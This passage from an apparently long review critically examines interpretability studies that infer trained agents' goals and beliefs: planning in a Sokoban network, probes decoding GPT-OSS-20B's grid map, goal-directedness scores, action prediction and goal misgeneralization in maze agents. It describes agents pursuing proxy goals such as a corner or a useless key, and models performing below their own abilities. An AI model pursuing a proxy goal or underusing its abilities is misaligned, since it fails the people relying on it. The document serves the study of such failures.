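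The case that the network plans is strong. It builds possible routes, drops some that fail, and acts on what remains. This explanation also helped fix a failure on boards much larger than those in training, where the activations along a path fade before the path is complete. Multiplying the weights that maintain the network's memory by 1.2 let it solve a family of zigzag levels up to 25×25, where it had failed above 15×15. The other scalings tested worked less well.

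It is more doubtful that the network has a value function for plans. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues looked for a representation of each plan's value and didn't find one. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network doesn't generate several plans and pick the one with the highest value. The 2025 study instead treats the strength of the path activations as the value, since stronger paths survive and weaker ones disappear.

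That is a fair description of the strength's role in the competition. But a value function normally estimates how good an outcome would be, and this strength also depends on how straight a path is and how soon it connects. I would say the network searches for routes that connect boxes to targets. Whether that makes it an optimiser depends on how strictly we define the word, but the claim that it searches for routes is enough to predict the surprising choice of the 13-square path.

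The study also leaves 21 of the network's 96 channels unlabeled. Its main text says these channels are sometimes important and seem to help with harder levels, but a table in the appendix describes them as not very useful.

Some labels are also imprecise. Taufeeque and colleagues tried to predict each channel's activations from the current board and the agent's later moves. The average correlation between predicted and real activations was 66% for box-movement channels, 51% for agent-movement channels and 48% for channels that combine directions. It was not much lower for unlabelled channels, at 40%. The researchers regard these figures as lower bounds because their linear model can't represent rejected plans or gradual changes. Even so, a label such as "combined path" leaves out much of what a channel does.

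The account of the agent's behaviour also has gaps. The agent sometimes pushes one box part of the way, moves another, and then returns to the first, and Taufeeque and colleagues can't say when it will switch. Moving the agent's starting position by one square can change which plan it chooses, for no apparent reason.

We could measure these gaps by writing the described algorithm as an ordinary program, running it on new levels and counting how often it chooses the same box, route and next move as the network. A standard Sokoban solver could serve as the baseline, showing how many choices we can predict just by assuming competent play. Taufeeque and colleagues test individual mechanisms but don't report a test of the whole account, so we have no completeness score to compare with the 99.7% for control.

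To check whether the mechanisms were peculiar to one network, the researchers trained four more DRC agents from different random starting points. All four had short- and long-term path channels and similar weights for extending paths, and most showed clear suppression between competing directions. The researchers warn that networks with a different design might learn another algorithm.

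## Comparing a language model's moves with the map decoded from its activations

When a language model acts as an agent, its instructions usually state the goal, but its mistakes are still ambiguous. If the goal lies to the right and the model moves left, it may be pursuing something else, or it may have misread where things are. Arghal and colleagues tried to distinguish a wrong goal from a wrong belief by decoding the model's map of its surroundings from its activations and checking whether each move made sense given that map.

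The agent is GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI. At every step it receives the whole grid as text, with one token (the unit of text a language model processes) per square. It writes out its reasoning, then chooses to move up, down, left or right. The grids range from 7×7 to 15×15, with wall densities from 0 (open floor) to 1 (a maze without loops). For each combination of size and density, the researchers generated ten grids and recorded ten runs on each.

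They also rotated, reflected and transposed the grids and swapped the start with the goal, and found no significant change in performance. If starts and goals are placed at random, this doesn't rule out an attraction to one corner. The attraction would help in some grids and hurt in others, both before and after a rotation, so average performance could stay the same.

### From activations to a predicted move

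The comparison has five steps:

1. Give the model a grid and record its activations in layer 15 at the last three tokens of the prompt, before it starts reasoning.
2. For each square, give a probe these activations together with the square's coordinates. The probe labels the square as agent, goal, wall, open floor or padding (for positions outside a smaller grid).
3. Take the square with the highest probability of being the agent and the one with the highest probability of being the goal. Together with the other labels, they make up the decoded map.
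4. Find the shortest routes on the decoded map and list the moves that begin one.
5. Check whether the model's move is on that list, and whether it is optimal in the real grid.

A move that is wrong in the real grid but optimal on the decoded map suggests that the model acted sensibly on a wrong belief about the grid. If a move is wrong on both, the model might have another goal, but it might also have planned badly, or the probe might have misread the activations. It is therefore easier to rule out a wrong goal with this method than to confirm one.

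### How good is the map?

Arghal and colleagues compared a linear probe with a nonlinear probe, which was a small neural network. The table shows how many squares each probe labelled correctly, and how often the nonlinear probe's best guess for the position of the agent or the goal was exactly right.

| Grid size | Squares, nonlinear probe | Squares, linear probe | Agent's exact position | Goal's exact position |
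|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7×7 | 72.4% | 20.3% | 83% | 80% |
| 9×9 | 69.4% | 28.7% | 45% | 52% |
| 11×11 | 74.7% | 31.6% | 42% | 37% |
| 13×13 | 70.7% | 27.6% | 27% | 40% |
| 15×15 | 69.0% | 39.1% | 40% | 20% |

The decoded map is imprecise. At most a fifth of the 15×15 maps can have both the agent and the goal in the right place, although the guessed positions are less than two squares off on average. In these grids, the probe labels the true goal square "goal" 87% of the time, but only 7% of the squares it labels "goal" are correct, so each map has about twelve "goal" squares.

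The probe's 72.4% accuracy is also only about 12 percentage points higher than always answering "wall" would score. Its accuracy on each kind of square implies that about 60% of the squares in the 7×7 grids are walls. Some of those walls are easy to identify because they form the outer border and the probe receives each square's coordinates. A useful baseline would be a probe given only the coordinates and the grid's size.

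Arghal and colleagues conclude from the gap between the two probes that the model encodes the grid nonlinearly. I don't think the comparison shows this. The linear probe adds separate contributions from the activations and the coordinates, so it can't directly compare a square's coordinates with a goal position stored in the activations. It would perform poorly even if the model stored that position linearly. A linear probe that predicted the goal's row and column from the activations alone would be a fairer test.

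### The real grid predicts the moves better

On average over the five grid sizes, 82.5% of the model's moves were optimal on the decoded map. Of the moves that were mistakes in the real grid, 57.9% were optimal on the decoded map. The table breaks down these results from Arghal and colleagues by grid size and wall density.

| Grids | Optimal in the real grid | Optimal on the decoded map | Mistakes that fit the decoded map |
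|---|---|---|---|
| 7×7 | 97.3% | 90.1% | 48.3% |
| 9×9 | 95.2% | 88.2% | 42.4% |
| 11×11 | 84.1% | 77.3% | 74.2% |
| 13×13 | 79.4% | 78.5% | 64.5% |
| 15×15 | 78.7% | 78.5% | 60.1% |
| Density 0 | 100.0% | 94.6% | – |
| Density 0.2 | 94.5% | 89.1% | 88.4% |
| Density 0.4 | 88.9% | 90.0% | 82.4% |
| Density 0.6 | 87.3% | 80.3% | 49.6% |
| Density 0.8 | 84.4% | 75.4% | 47.8% |
| Density 1 | 66.6% | 65.8% | 37.4% |

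The 57.9% figure weights every grid size equally, however few mistakes the model made there. Weighting the rows by their mistake rates gives about 63% from the sizes and 51% from the densities, so we can't be much more precise than "somewhat more than half".

The 82.5% has a more serious problem, which is that the real grid does better. It predicts 86.9% of the moves, and it beats the decoded map at every size and at every density except 0.4. Most moves are optimal on both maps, so they can't tell us which one the model is following. Combining the columns of the table, and averaging over sizes, gives roughly this split:

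| The move is optimal | Share of moves |
|---|---|
| On both maps | 74% |
| Only in the real grid | 13% |
| Only on the decoded map | 8% |
| On neither | 5% |

(Arghal and colleagues report an average of 83.9% for moves that are optimal on both. That can't be right, because at most sizes their figure is higher than the share that is optimal on the decoded map alone. It may instead measure how often the two maps recommend the same move.)

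The 21% of moves that are optimal on only one map help distinguish whether the model's choices fit the real grid or the decoded map better, as decision squares did for the cheese and the corner. About three of these moves are optimal on the real grid for every two that are optimal on the decoded map, but the gap depends on grid size. In 7×7 grids, 8.5% of moves are optimal only on the real grid and 1.3% only on the decoded map, while in 15×15 grids the shares are almost equal, at 13.0% and 12.8%.

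The model may still have an internal map, because the decoded map contains the probe's errors as well as the model's. Also, the probe reads activations from before the model starts reasoning. While it reasons, the model can attend to the grid in the prompt, so it may not have relied on what the probe found at three tokens.

### Would random mistakes fit the map too?

A mistake can fit a wrong map by chance. Suppose the real grid has one best move and the decoded map has a different best move. The model can make three different mistakes, so a random mistake fits the decoded map a third of the time. If the decoded map has two best moves, both wrong in the real grid, a random mistake fits two thirds of the time. An open grid often has two equally good moves, whereas a maze has one. So chance could explain part of the fall from 88.4% at density 0.2 to 37.4% at density 1.

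Arghal and colleagues don't report how many mistakes would fit the decoded map by chance. One way to estimate this would be to move the agent and the goal on the real grid by random errors as large as the probe's, then count how many of the model's mistakes fit the resulting maps. The 57.9% would be weak evidence for wrong beliefs if these artificial maps fit 50% of the mistakes, but strong evidence if they fit 20%.

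The same question arises for their attempt to allow for the blur. They took the 3, 5 or 10 most probable positions for the agent and for the goal, instead of one each, and checked the move against this set. The moves then matched the decoded map more often than the real grid at all sizes and densities, and they interpret this as the model planning under uncertainty about where things are. But each extra position can also make more moves count as correct. If the candidate goals lie on all four sides of the agent, any move on open floor counts as correct.

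The baseline for this test is the score of an agent that moves at random, which equals the average share of the four moves that the candidates permit. Arghal and colleagues don't report this score, but anyone could calculate it from the runs and probe predictions they have published.

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, avoid this problem by weighting each possible state by its decoded probability. Their follow-up, which shares four authors with the original study, tested the same model on a single 9×9 layout with a key and a locked door. They define the belief–action gap as

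$$R=\max_{a'}\ \mathbb{E}_{s\sim q}\big[g(T(s,a'))\big]-\mathbb{E}_{s\sim q}\big[g(T(s,a))\big]$$

where $q$ is the decoded distribution over states, $a$ is the model's move, $T(s,a)$ is the state that the move leads to, and $g$ is the value of a state, which they infer from the model's other moves. A blurry map no longer excuses every move, because the model's move has to compete with the best single move under the same blur.

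The gap fell from 0.467 when the model had to answer at once to 0.268 when it reasoned first. The moves therefore became more consistent with the decoded map, even though the map became less accurate. The probe identified the exact square 34.8% of the time before reasoning and 13.1% after, compared with 2.6% for guessing. The result also depends on $g$, which isn't very accurate. In unseen states, $g$ correctly predicted 29.2% of the model's moves before reasoning and 45.2% after, compared with 25% for random guessing.

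### Mistakes despite correct information

Okcu and colleagues also asked the model directly, in 15 situations, whether the neighbouring square in each direction was a wall, and it was right every time. Probes on the model's activations from before it reasoned were right between 73% and 100% of the time, depending on the direction. So the decoded map can show a gap in a wall that the model correctly reports when asked.

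In three cases where the model walked into a wall, it correctly reported, when asked, that the way was blocked. This weakens the inference that the model had a wrong belief whenever its mistake fits the decoded map. The three cases were hand-picked, so they don't show how common this is, and the question may have prompted the model to check something it hadn't checked when it moved. Still, a mistake could come from failing to use correct information, rather than from a wrong belief or a wrong goal.

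A related failure occurs in strategic games. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, used linear probes to decode what three models, including GPT-OSS-20B, had inferred about hidden facts such as an opponent's cards. Acting optimally on the decoded information would have raised payoffs in about 95% of games. They also trained an equally simple predictor on the raw information in the prompt. It did nearly as well as the probes at predicting an opponent's fixed strategy but stayed near chance at predicting an opponent's type, so the models must have inferred something about the type. There is no similar evidence for the grid-world map, because the prompt already states what is on every square.

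### Replacing the activations

A map that can be decoded from a model's activations may not influence its moves, as the Sokoban probes showed for some features. Arghal and colleagues tested this by replacing the model's activations on a 7×7 grid with those from the same grid with the agent or goal moved. They used only pairs of grids that had no optimal move in common and on which the model chose correctly. They replaced activations at the tokens for the whole grid, at the tokens for the changed squares, just before the model's reasoning and just after it.

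Replacing a single layer never changed the move in 456 attempts. Replacing all layers at once, either at the grid's tokens or at the token just before the answer, did change it. In 144 control cases where both grids required the same move, the move did not change, so the replacement doesn't simply disrupt the model.

We learn little about goals from either successful edit. Replacing every layer at the grid's tokens amounts to showing the model the other grid. Replacing every layer just before the answer comes close to overwriting the answer, much like editing the channels next to the output in the Sokoban network. The failed edits are more informative, but they don't show that the model ignores the map, because after an edit to layer 15, the original grid can still reach later tokens through the layers below. Still, the decoded goal position doesn't yet qualify as a goal representation, because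 nobody has shown that changing it where the probe reads it changes where the model goes.

Okcu and colleagues changed the model's moves much more reliably by editing its written reasoning than by steering its activations. When they added a sentence to the reasoning saying that the model's second choice was correct, the model switched to it in every case where its confidence in its eventual move was below 70%, and in 62.5% of cases where it was at least 95%. A neutral sentence changed the move 9.6% of the time. Adding a steering vector to the activations of the last few reasoning tokens produced the intended move in only 3.6% of cases, the same rate as a random vector. Telling the model the answer is a crude intervention, but the results suggest that much of the decision depends on the written reasoning.

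### Plans before and after reasoning

Arghal and colleagues also trained a probe to read all of the model's next ten moves at once from its activations. They scored it by how often the first $N$ moves were all correct. Random guessing would score $0.25^N$, which is 25% for one move and 0.1% for five.

Arghal and colleagues' best probe predicted the next move 66.5% of the time from activations after reasoning, compared with 41.5% from activations before reasoning. The activations after reasoning also gave better predictions for sequences of up to four moves. For longer sequences, the activations from before reasoning did better, with an accuracy of 7.3% for five moves, 5.0% for six and 3.8% for seven. The share of map squares labelled correctly also fell during reasoning, from 75% to 60%. The researchers infer that reasoning shifts the activations from the wider layout towards the immediate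 choice.

All these scores are far above $0.25^N$, but that is a very low baseline for a walk through a grid, where moves tend to repeat. If the model continued in the same direction 70% of the time, picking one direction at random and predicting it for all five moves would be right 6% of the time. That is about sixty times the baseline and not far below the probe's 7.3%. The probe's own results hint at such repetition. Before reasoning, it gets the first move right 41.5% of the time, but once it has the earlier moves right, it gets each of the next four right about 65% of the time. There is therefore good evidence that the activations contain the next move, but testing for a longer plan requires a baseline that accounts for the model's usual movement patterns.

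### The useless key

If the model has a second objective, we should look for it where the two objectives lead to different moves. The grids with a useless key are such a case. In these grids, the model picked up the key in 17% of runs and made 75% of its non-optimal moves towards it. When a door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs, so it can use a key as a means of reaching the goal. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model learned to associate keys with progress from the many games in its training data, and that this association competes with the goal in the prompt.

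The instructions are another possible source. They explain keys and doors at length, even when the grid has no door, and emphasize that the model must pick up the key before it can open a door. A model that overapplies this instruction would also fetch useless keys. Removing that passage, or replacing the key with an unfamiliar object, would help distinguish the two explanations.

The 75% is also based on few moves. The 100 runs lasted at most 30 moves each and 97.2% of moves were optimal, so at most 84 were non-optimal. On open floor, about half of random moves would head towards the key, and the share could be higher if the key lies away from the route to the goal. In the grids with two equally short routes, we don't know how often the model took the key's route when the key was absent, so we can't tell how much of the 67.3% is due to the key. The success rate was lower with the key present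 by about four runs in a hundred, which could easily be chance.

I think the key probably does attract the model, but these tests don't show whether reaching the key is a competing objective or the model wrongly represents the key as part of the task. The decoded map could help distinguish the two. If the probe placed the goal near the key on the runs where the model fetched it, that would point to a wrong representation. If the map had the goal in the right place and the model still went to the key, a competing objective would be more likely.

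### Adjusting for what the model can do

Everitt and colleagues separate inability from lack of pursuit without looking at activations, by adjusting the ceiling to the agent's own abilities. Their score is

$$\mathrm{GD}=\frac{\mathbb{E}[R_\pi]-\mathbb{E}[R_{\pi_0}]}{\max_{\pi_c}\mathbb{E}[R_{\pi_c}]-\mathbb{E}[R_{\pi_0}]}$$

where $R_\pi$ is the reward the agent earns, $R_{\pi_0}$ is the reward from random actions, and $\pi_c$ ranges over policies with the agent's own level of ability. Suppose random towers average 15 cm, the model builds 17 cm, and a model with its measuring skill could build 18 cm. The score is then 2/3, even if a perfect builder would reach 19 cm.

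In tests run in March and April 2025, eight models ranked in roughly the same order on each of four block-stacking tasks, which suggests that the score captures something stable about a model. Telling a model to "really go for it" raised its performance, but not to the level its abilities allowed. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but it measured each only once before moving on.

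The two approaches can judge the same move differently. Suppose GPT-OSS-20B walks into a wall that is missing from the decoded map. The move looks reasonable on that map, so Arghal and colleagues' method would attribute it to a wrong belief. But Okcu and colleagues found that the model correctly answered 93.9% of questions about neighbouring walls in situations where it had tended to fail. By the logic of Everitt and colleagues, the model had the ability to avoid the wall and didn't use it, so the move would count against its goal-directedness.

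Everitt and colleagues' score measures only how well a model pursues the goal stated in the prompt. A model that went off to collect a key would lose points just as a careless one would, so the score can't separate the two cases. The score also assumes that, when the task is split into parts, the model does its best on each part alone. If it doesn't, the estimated ceiling on its performance is too low and the score is too high.

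## Predicting later actions and choices in unfamiliar environments

Someone who studies enough of an agent's runs can usually find an explanation that fits them. To guard against this, we settle on an explanation first, then score its predictions on held-out cases, which were not used to form it. How much we can learn from a good score depends on how the new cases differ from the old ones.

The easiest test uses new episodes from the same generator, as the random splits in the maze regression did. Those splits show that the regression didn't just memorise particular mazes. But the new mazes share every regularity of the old ones, including the distribution of cheese positions. A harder test withholds some cheese positions when fitting the rule, so the rule has to extrapolate. For example, we could fit it on mazes with cheese in the upper half of the picture and test it on mazes with cheese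 in the lower half.

Predicting later actions is usually even harder, because errors compound. If a predictor gets each move right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets five moves in a row right only 86% of the time. The predictor also has to anticipate what the agent will see after each move.

The hardest test uses environments where the candidate goals lead to different actions. For example, once the cheese is moved out of the corner, an agent seeking the cheese would head to a different place from one seeking the corner. Both goals fit the agent's past behaviour, so a correct prediction has to draw on other evidence.

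### Five moves ahead in Sokoban

Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024), in *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tried to predict the next five moves of four kinds of Sokoban agent. The four kinds differ in how much planning they do, and so in what a predictor can read from them:

| Agent | How it plans | Inner state given to the predictor |
|---|---|---|
| MuZero | Explicitly, with a hand-written search through a learned world model | The sequence of moves that the search visited most |
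| Thinker | Explicitly, with a search that it learns to direct | All the sequences it simulated, with a summary of the search |
| DRC | Implicitly, in its activations | Its memory at every tick |
| IMPALA | Not noticeably | Its last convolutional layer |

Here, a world model is a network that predicts what will happen after each move. Chung and colleagues trained every agent for 25 million steps, then trained predictors on up to 50,000 steps of play and tested them on 10,000 more. The first task was to predict the agent's next five moves, and a prediction counted as correct only if all five were right. In the second task, they painted a random empty square blue, which had no effect on the game, and predicted whether the agent would stand on it within five moves.

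A predictor that saw only the current board and move got all five of MuZero's next moves right 40% of the time. When it also saw MuZero's plan, it got them all right 87% of the time. If all five moves were equally predictable, accuracy per move would have risen from 83% to 97%. Thinker's plans helped about as much, while the activations of DRC and IMPALA helped only moderately.

Explicit plans have two advantages for predicting actions. First, MuZero and Thinker tend to follow their plans, although MuZero searches again before each move and may change its plan. Second, the plans already consist of moves, so the predictor has little to decode, whereas it must learn from examples how to read a plan in DRC's activations. Chung and colleagues couldn't tell whether DRC's activations helped because they contained a plan or because they were easier to learn from than the raw board. IMPALA's activations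 also helped, even though IMPALA doesn't seem to plan, so easier input probably accounts for some of the gain.

The activations of DRC and IMPALA didn't help at all with predictions about the blue square, probably because the square never affected reward, so training didn't push these networks to represent it. The explicit planners' world models did represent it, because Chung and colleagues had trained them to predict the whole picture. An agent's activations may therefore not help forecast a side effect we care about, since the agent may be about to cause it without representing it.

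### Running a copy of the agent

The other method ran DRC and IMPALA for five steps inside a learned world model and gave the predictor the result. This worked even better than reading the explicit planners' plans. The world model was close to perfect in Sokoban, so the simulated agent did almost exactly what the real one would do.

Chung and colleagues then made an accurate world model harder to learn in three ways:

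- They shrank the model to a quarter of its channels. In one example, it showed a box passing through a wall, and the blue square vanished.
- They made the game ignore the agent's move a quarter of the time, which a deterministic model can't represent.
- They displayed the player up to one square away from its true position.

Accuracy on the next five moves generally fell less for the explicit plans than for the simulations. A search can still find the right move when the model's pictures are poor if its reward estimates are good. A simulated agent has to act on those pictures, and it may behave strangely when they look unlike anything it saw in training. Results for the blue square were mixed because a poor world model often gets the square itself wrong.

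A perfect simulation of the maze agent would predict its next moves in any maze as well as possible, but it would not explain why the agent makes them. A score on held-out data is evidence for a goal hypothesis only when the predictions come from that hypothesis. MuZero's plan has a similar limitation, because a plan is not a goal. The test levels in this study came from the usual generator, so the study covers new episodes and later time steps but not changed goals.

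### Levels where two goals recommend different behaviour

Abdel Sadek and colleagues did test changed goals. They call a level non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the intended one:

$$\arg\max_{\pi} V^{\tilde R}(\pi;\theta)\ \subseteq\ \arg\max_{\pi} V^{R}(\pi;\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ is the level, $R$ the intended goal, $\tilde R$ the proxy, and $V$ the expected return. When the cheese is in the corner, the shortest route to the cheese is also the shortest route to the corner, so the level is non-distinguishing. When the cheese is elsewhere and the agent can reach it, some policy that is optimal for the proxy misses the cheese, so the level is distinguishing. This label applies to the whole level, so we would still want to score decision squares separately.

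The study used three tasks in 13×13 mazes and varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison. The last column shows the approximate share needed for standard training to produce agents that pursued the intended goal.

| Task | Intended goal | Proxy goal | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top-left corner | 10% |
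| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | 1% |
| Keys and chests | Open chests | Collect keys | 10% |

To tell a wrong goal from a lack of skill, Abdel Sadek and colleagues measured return on the intended goal in 256 distinguishing levels, return on the proxy in the same kind of level, and return in non-distinguishing levels. Agents trained on too few distinguishing levels did badly on the first measure and well on the other two, so they could navigate but went to the wrong place. In the keys task, where a proxy return is hard to define, the researchers counted how many keys the agent was carrying. An agent can earn both the intended and proxy returns in a distinguishing level, as when a mouse visits the corner and then fetches the cheese.

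This study predicts an agent's behaviour from the share of distinguishing levels in training and the training method. The main alternative to standard training uses an adversary that seeks out levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible return. In the corner task, every version of this method produced the intended behaviour with only 1% distinguishing levels. The strongest version did so in all three tasks at every share above zero, but it calculated the best possible return exactly, which is rarely feasible. With a practical estimate instead, the same adversary did worse than standard training in the keys and chests task.

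Abdel Sadek and colleagues mapped where individual agents succeed by placing the cheese at 122 positions in one layout, but they didn't look inside the networks. More distinguishing levels and better training methods made agents reliable at more positions, but some agents still had blind spots. Testing a few random positions would easily miss these. If an agent fails at three of the 122 positions, a test of ten random ones has a 77% chance of finding no failure.

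### Predicting preferences from training history

Brown and Young asked which goals an agent carries into new settings, and whether its training history predicts them. They trained 298 agents in 8×8 mazes to reach an object of a given colour and shape. Some agents trained in one stage, and others in two stages with different targets. Some also trained with a distractor, an object that gave no reward. Brown and Young tested the agents with pairs of objects, which included colours and shapes that had never earned any agent a reward.

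Shape usually mattered more than colour, and crosses mattered most. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds. When the two targets shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the preference for that feature and left the preference for the new one weak. An agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross preferred red more strongly than before, but its preference for crosses was much weaker than that of an agent trained only on the red cross.

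Their predictor, latent policy gradients, replaces each network of 4.8 million parameters with ten numbers $w$. An object with features $\phi$ has the value $v=\phi\cdot Sw$, where the matrix $S$ records how readily each feature is learned and how features spill over into each other. In a maze with objects $a$ and $b$, the predicted probability of reaching $a$ first is

$$\frac{e^{v_a}}{e^{v_a}+e^{v_b}+1}$$

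where the 1 stands for reaching neither. To predict an agent's preferences, the method imitates its training by changing $w$ step by step to make the rewarded object more likely. Without distractors, each stage ends near

$$w'=w+\frac{1/\tau-\phi_g\cdot Sw}{\lVert S^{\top}\phi_g\rVert^2}\,S^{\top}\phi_g$$

where $\phi_g$ describes the target and $\tau$ limits how strongly the agent can come to favour it. The update changes $w$ just enough to give the target the value $1/\tau$, and leaves everything unrelated to the target alone. This is why old goals can survive new training.

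From the published values of $S$, $\tau$ and the starting point, we can calculate that training on a red cross should give the red cross a value of 1.43, a blue cross 0.57 and a red ring −1.34. In a maze with a blue cross and a red ring, the agent should reach the cross first 58% of the time, the ring first 9% and neither 33%. The real agent trained on a red cross did strongly prefer crosses to red objects.

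All 298 agents share the same 57 fitted constants. Brown and Young fitted these constants on some training histories, then used them to predict the behaviour of agents with other histories. The table gives the average KL divergence, which is the cross-entropy minus its lowest possible value, so lower is better.

| Agents held out | Uniform guess | Only the last stage counts | Full model |
|---|---|---|---|
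| A random quarter of training histories | 0.368 | 0.207 | 0.153 |
| All two-stage agents | 0.378 | 0.264 | 0.185 |
| All agents trained with distractors | 0.366 | 0.190 | 0.154 |

The last two rows are harder tests because the held-out agents had a kind of training that the fit did not include. For the random quarter, fitting a value for each object to each agent's own behaviour gives 0.092. The model closes 78% of the gap between the uniform guess and that figure without using the held-out agents' behaviour. A version that ignores the order of the stages closes 77%, so the order effects are real but add little to the prediction.

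The uniform guess is a weak baseline. Agents ignore most objects, so a predictor that knew only how often the average agent reaches neither object would beat it. Brown and Young also report that the model identifies the preferred object in 87.71% of clear-cut pairs, but those agents were included in the fit. Like the minimax-regret study, this one examined only behaviour. The ten numbers summarise preferences, and nobody has checked whether anything in the networks' activations corresponds to them.

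### What behaviour in training can't settle

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* proves how much an observer can infer about an agent's choices after a change in the environment. The argument makes these assumptions:

- The agent picks the action with the highest expected utility, according to its own model of the world.
- That model is right about the effects of every action in the training environment.
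- The observer knows the agent's utility and has enough data to know those effects too.

We still don't know what the agent expects in unfamiliar environments. The paper's example is a medical AI that chooses between treatments A and B. We want to use it for patients who also take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at a level that 40% of patients had in training. In one world model, A would help 80% of these patients and B would help 20%. In another, A would help 40% and B would help 80%. Both models fit all the training data, so we can't tell which treatment the AI will choose.

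For a single choice with two outcomes, success and failure, let $\Delta$ be how much higher the agent expects the success rate of A to be than that of B once the change fixes some condition at $z$. The tightest guarantee from training behaviour is

$$\Delta\ \ge\ P_A(\text{success},z)+P_B(\text{failure},z)-1$$

where the probabilities come from training. We can rule out B only if the right-hand side is positive. In the example it is 0.4 + 0.2 − 1 = −0.4, and the same calculation for ruling out A gives −0.8. If the actions don't affect how often $z$ occurs, neither probability can exceed the frequency of $z$. So we can never rule anything out when $z$ held less than half the time in training.

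The maze agent never encountered cheese in the bottom-right corner during training, so both probabilities are zero and the guarantee is −1, the lowest possible value. The formula applies only loosely here because the maze involves a sequence of choices. The paper also proves that if the agent knows something will change but we don't know how, we cannot rule out any action, however much training behaviour we observe.

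The most troublesome assumption here is that we know the agent's utility, since the agent's goal is what we want to find out. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* raises this objection, pointing to goal misgeneralization. The original paper partly allows for it. If the medical AI pursues its own notion of health, which holds at least 90% of the time when the official measure does, the two guarantees weaken from −0.4 and −0.8 to −0.64 and −0.82. If there is no known link between that notion and the official measure, both guarantees fall to −1.

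These are worst cases over every world model that fits the data, however contrived, and trained networks probably don't generalise in arbitrary ways. The successful predictions above don't contradict the theorem, because they relied on extra information. The maze regression learned from runs in which the cheese had already moved, and Brown and Young had seen other agents of the same design in the new settings. The theorem partly allows for such information, since its guarantees get tighter when we can watch the agent in several environments.

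### What a goal representation would have to add

The same paper shows that knowing something about the structure of the agent's world model can tighten the guarantees. A goal representation could supply this knowledge, but only if it meets three demanding conditions. We would have to find it using only the training environment. It would have to differ between agents that behave identically there but differently elsewhere. And it would have to keep its meaning after the environment changes, which channel 121 in the maze network doesn't.

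In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) show that predicting a model's behavior on unfamiliar inputs is possible in a simple case. They trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets. Each training string either had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and was properly nested, or failed both conditions. A network could therefore reach perfect accuracy on the training data by learning either to count brackets or to check the nesting. The two rules give different answers on strings such as "))((", which have equal numbers of each bracket but are not properly nested.

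Li and colleagues looked at attention, which determines how much each part of the input contributes to the network's answer. In some networks, attention on ordinary strings separated the positions where too many brackets had closed from the rest. These networks usually rejected the badly nested strings. Knowing about the pattern improved the researchers' predictions even when they already knew the training settings, such as the number of layers. In this case, attention did distinguish between networks that behaved alike on familiar data.

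However, when they disabled the attention heads responsible, some turned out to suppress the nesting rule instead of carrying it out. A feature can therefore predict which rule a network will follow without helping to implement it. Such a feature wouldn't count as a goal representation, but it would still be useful for forecasting. The prediction also depends on a pattern across many networks, which classify strings rather than act. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) describes such forecasts as promising but says detecting failures to generalise remains a significant challenge.

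### A test on the maze agent

The maze agent would suit a test of this kind, because we can generate as many mazes as we like and compute the right answers exactly. Mini and colleagues chose the strength of one edit on a single maze and used it on others, which is a start. A fuller test would go as follows:

1. Set aside a group of wall layouts and a group of cheese positions. Score new layouts, new positions and the combination of both separately, since an explanation may cope with one change and not the other.
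2. On the remaining mazes, settle everything that we could otherwise adjust later: which channels to use, how to turn their activations into a single cheese signal, how strong that signal must be for the agent to turn towards the cheese, and how strong each edit should be.
3. Write down the predicted probability of each turn at the decision squares of the untouched mazes. Do the same for runs where an edit marks a chosen square, including squares where the hypothesis says that the edit will fail.
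4. Run the network and score the predictions with cross-entropy. Its own action probabilities give the ceiling.
5. Score some rivals that had the same mazes to learn from, such as a constant guess, a regression on distances and eleven random channels.

With 1,000 test mazes, an accuracy of 82% has a standard error of 1.2 percentage points, which is larger than some of the differences between the regressions. Using 10,000 mazes reduces the standard error to 0.4 points.

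In an easier version, the cheese can be in many parts of the maze during step 2, and the channels would have to improve on the predictions of the regression on three distances. In the strict version, step 2 uses only mazes with the cheese in the top-right 5×5 squares, as in training. The agent always gets the cheese in these mazes, so a regression has no failures to learn from, and the obvious prediction from behaviour is that the agent will always get it. If predictions from the activations scored clearly better than that, we would have learned something from the activations about the agent's choices that we could not have learned from its training behaviour.

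The strict version still requires an estimate of how weak the cheese signal can get before the agent ignores it. We could get one by editing the signal at decision squares in the training mazes, weakening it gradually until the agent turns towards the corner. We could then look for signals below that level in the new mazes. To see whether the method works for more than one network, we could repeat the procedure on networks trained the same way from different random initial weights.

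The cheese-tracking channels could well fail the strict version. The steering experiments suggest that they mark where the cheese is rather than how strongly the agent will pursue it. If so, the signal might be just as strong for distant cheese that the agent walks past, and the predictions would be no better than always guessing "cheese". We would then have to look in later layers for the choice between cheese and corner.
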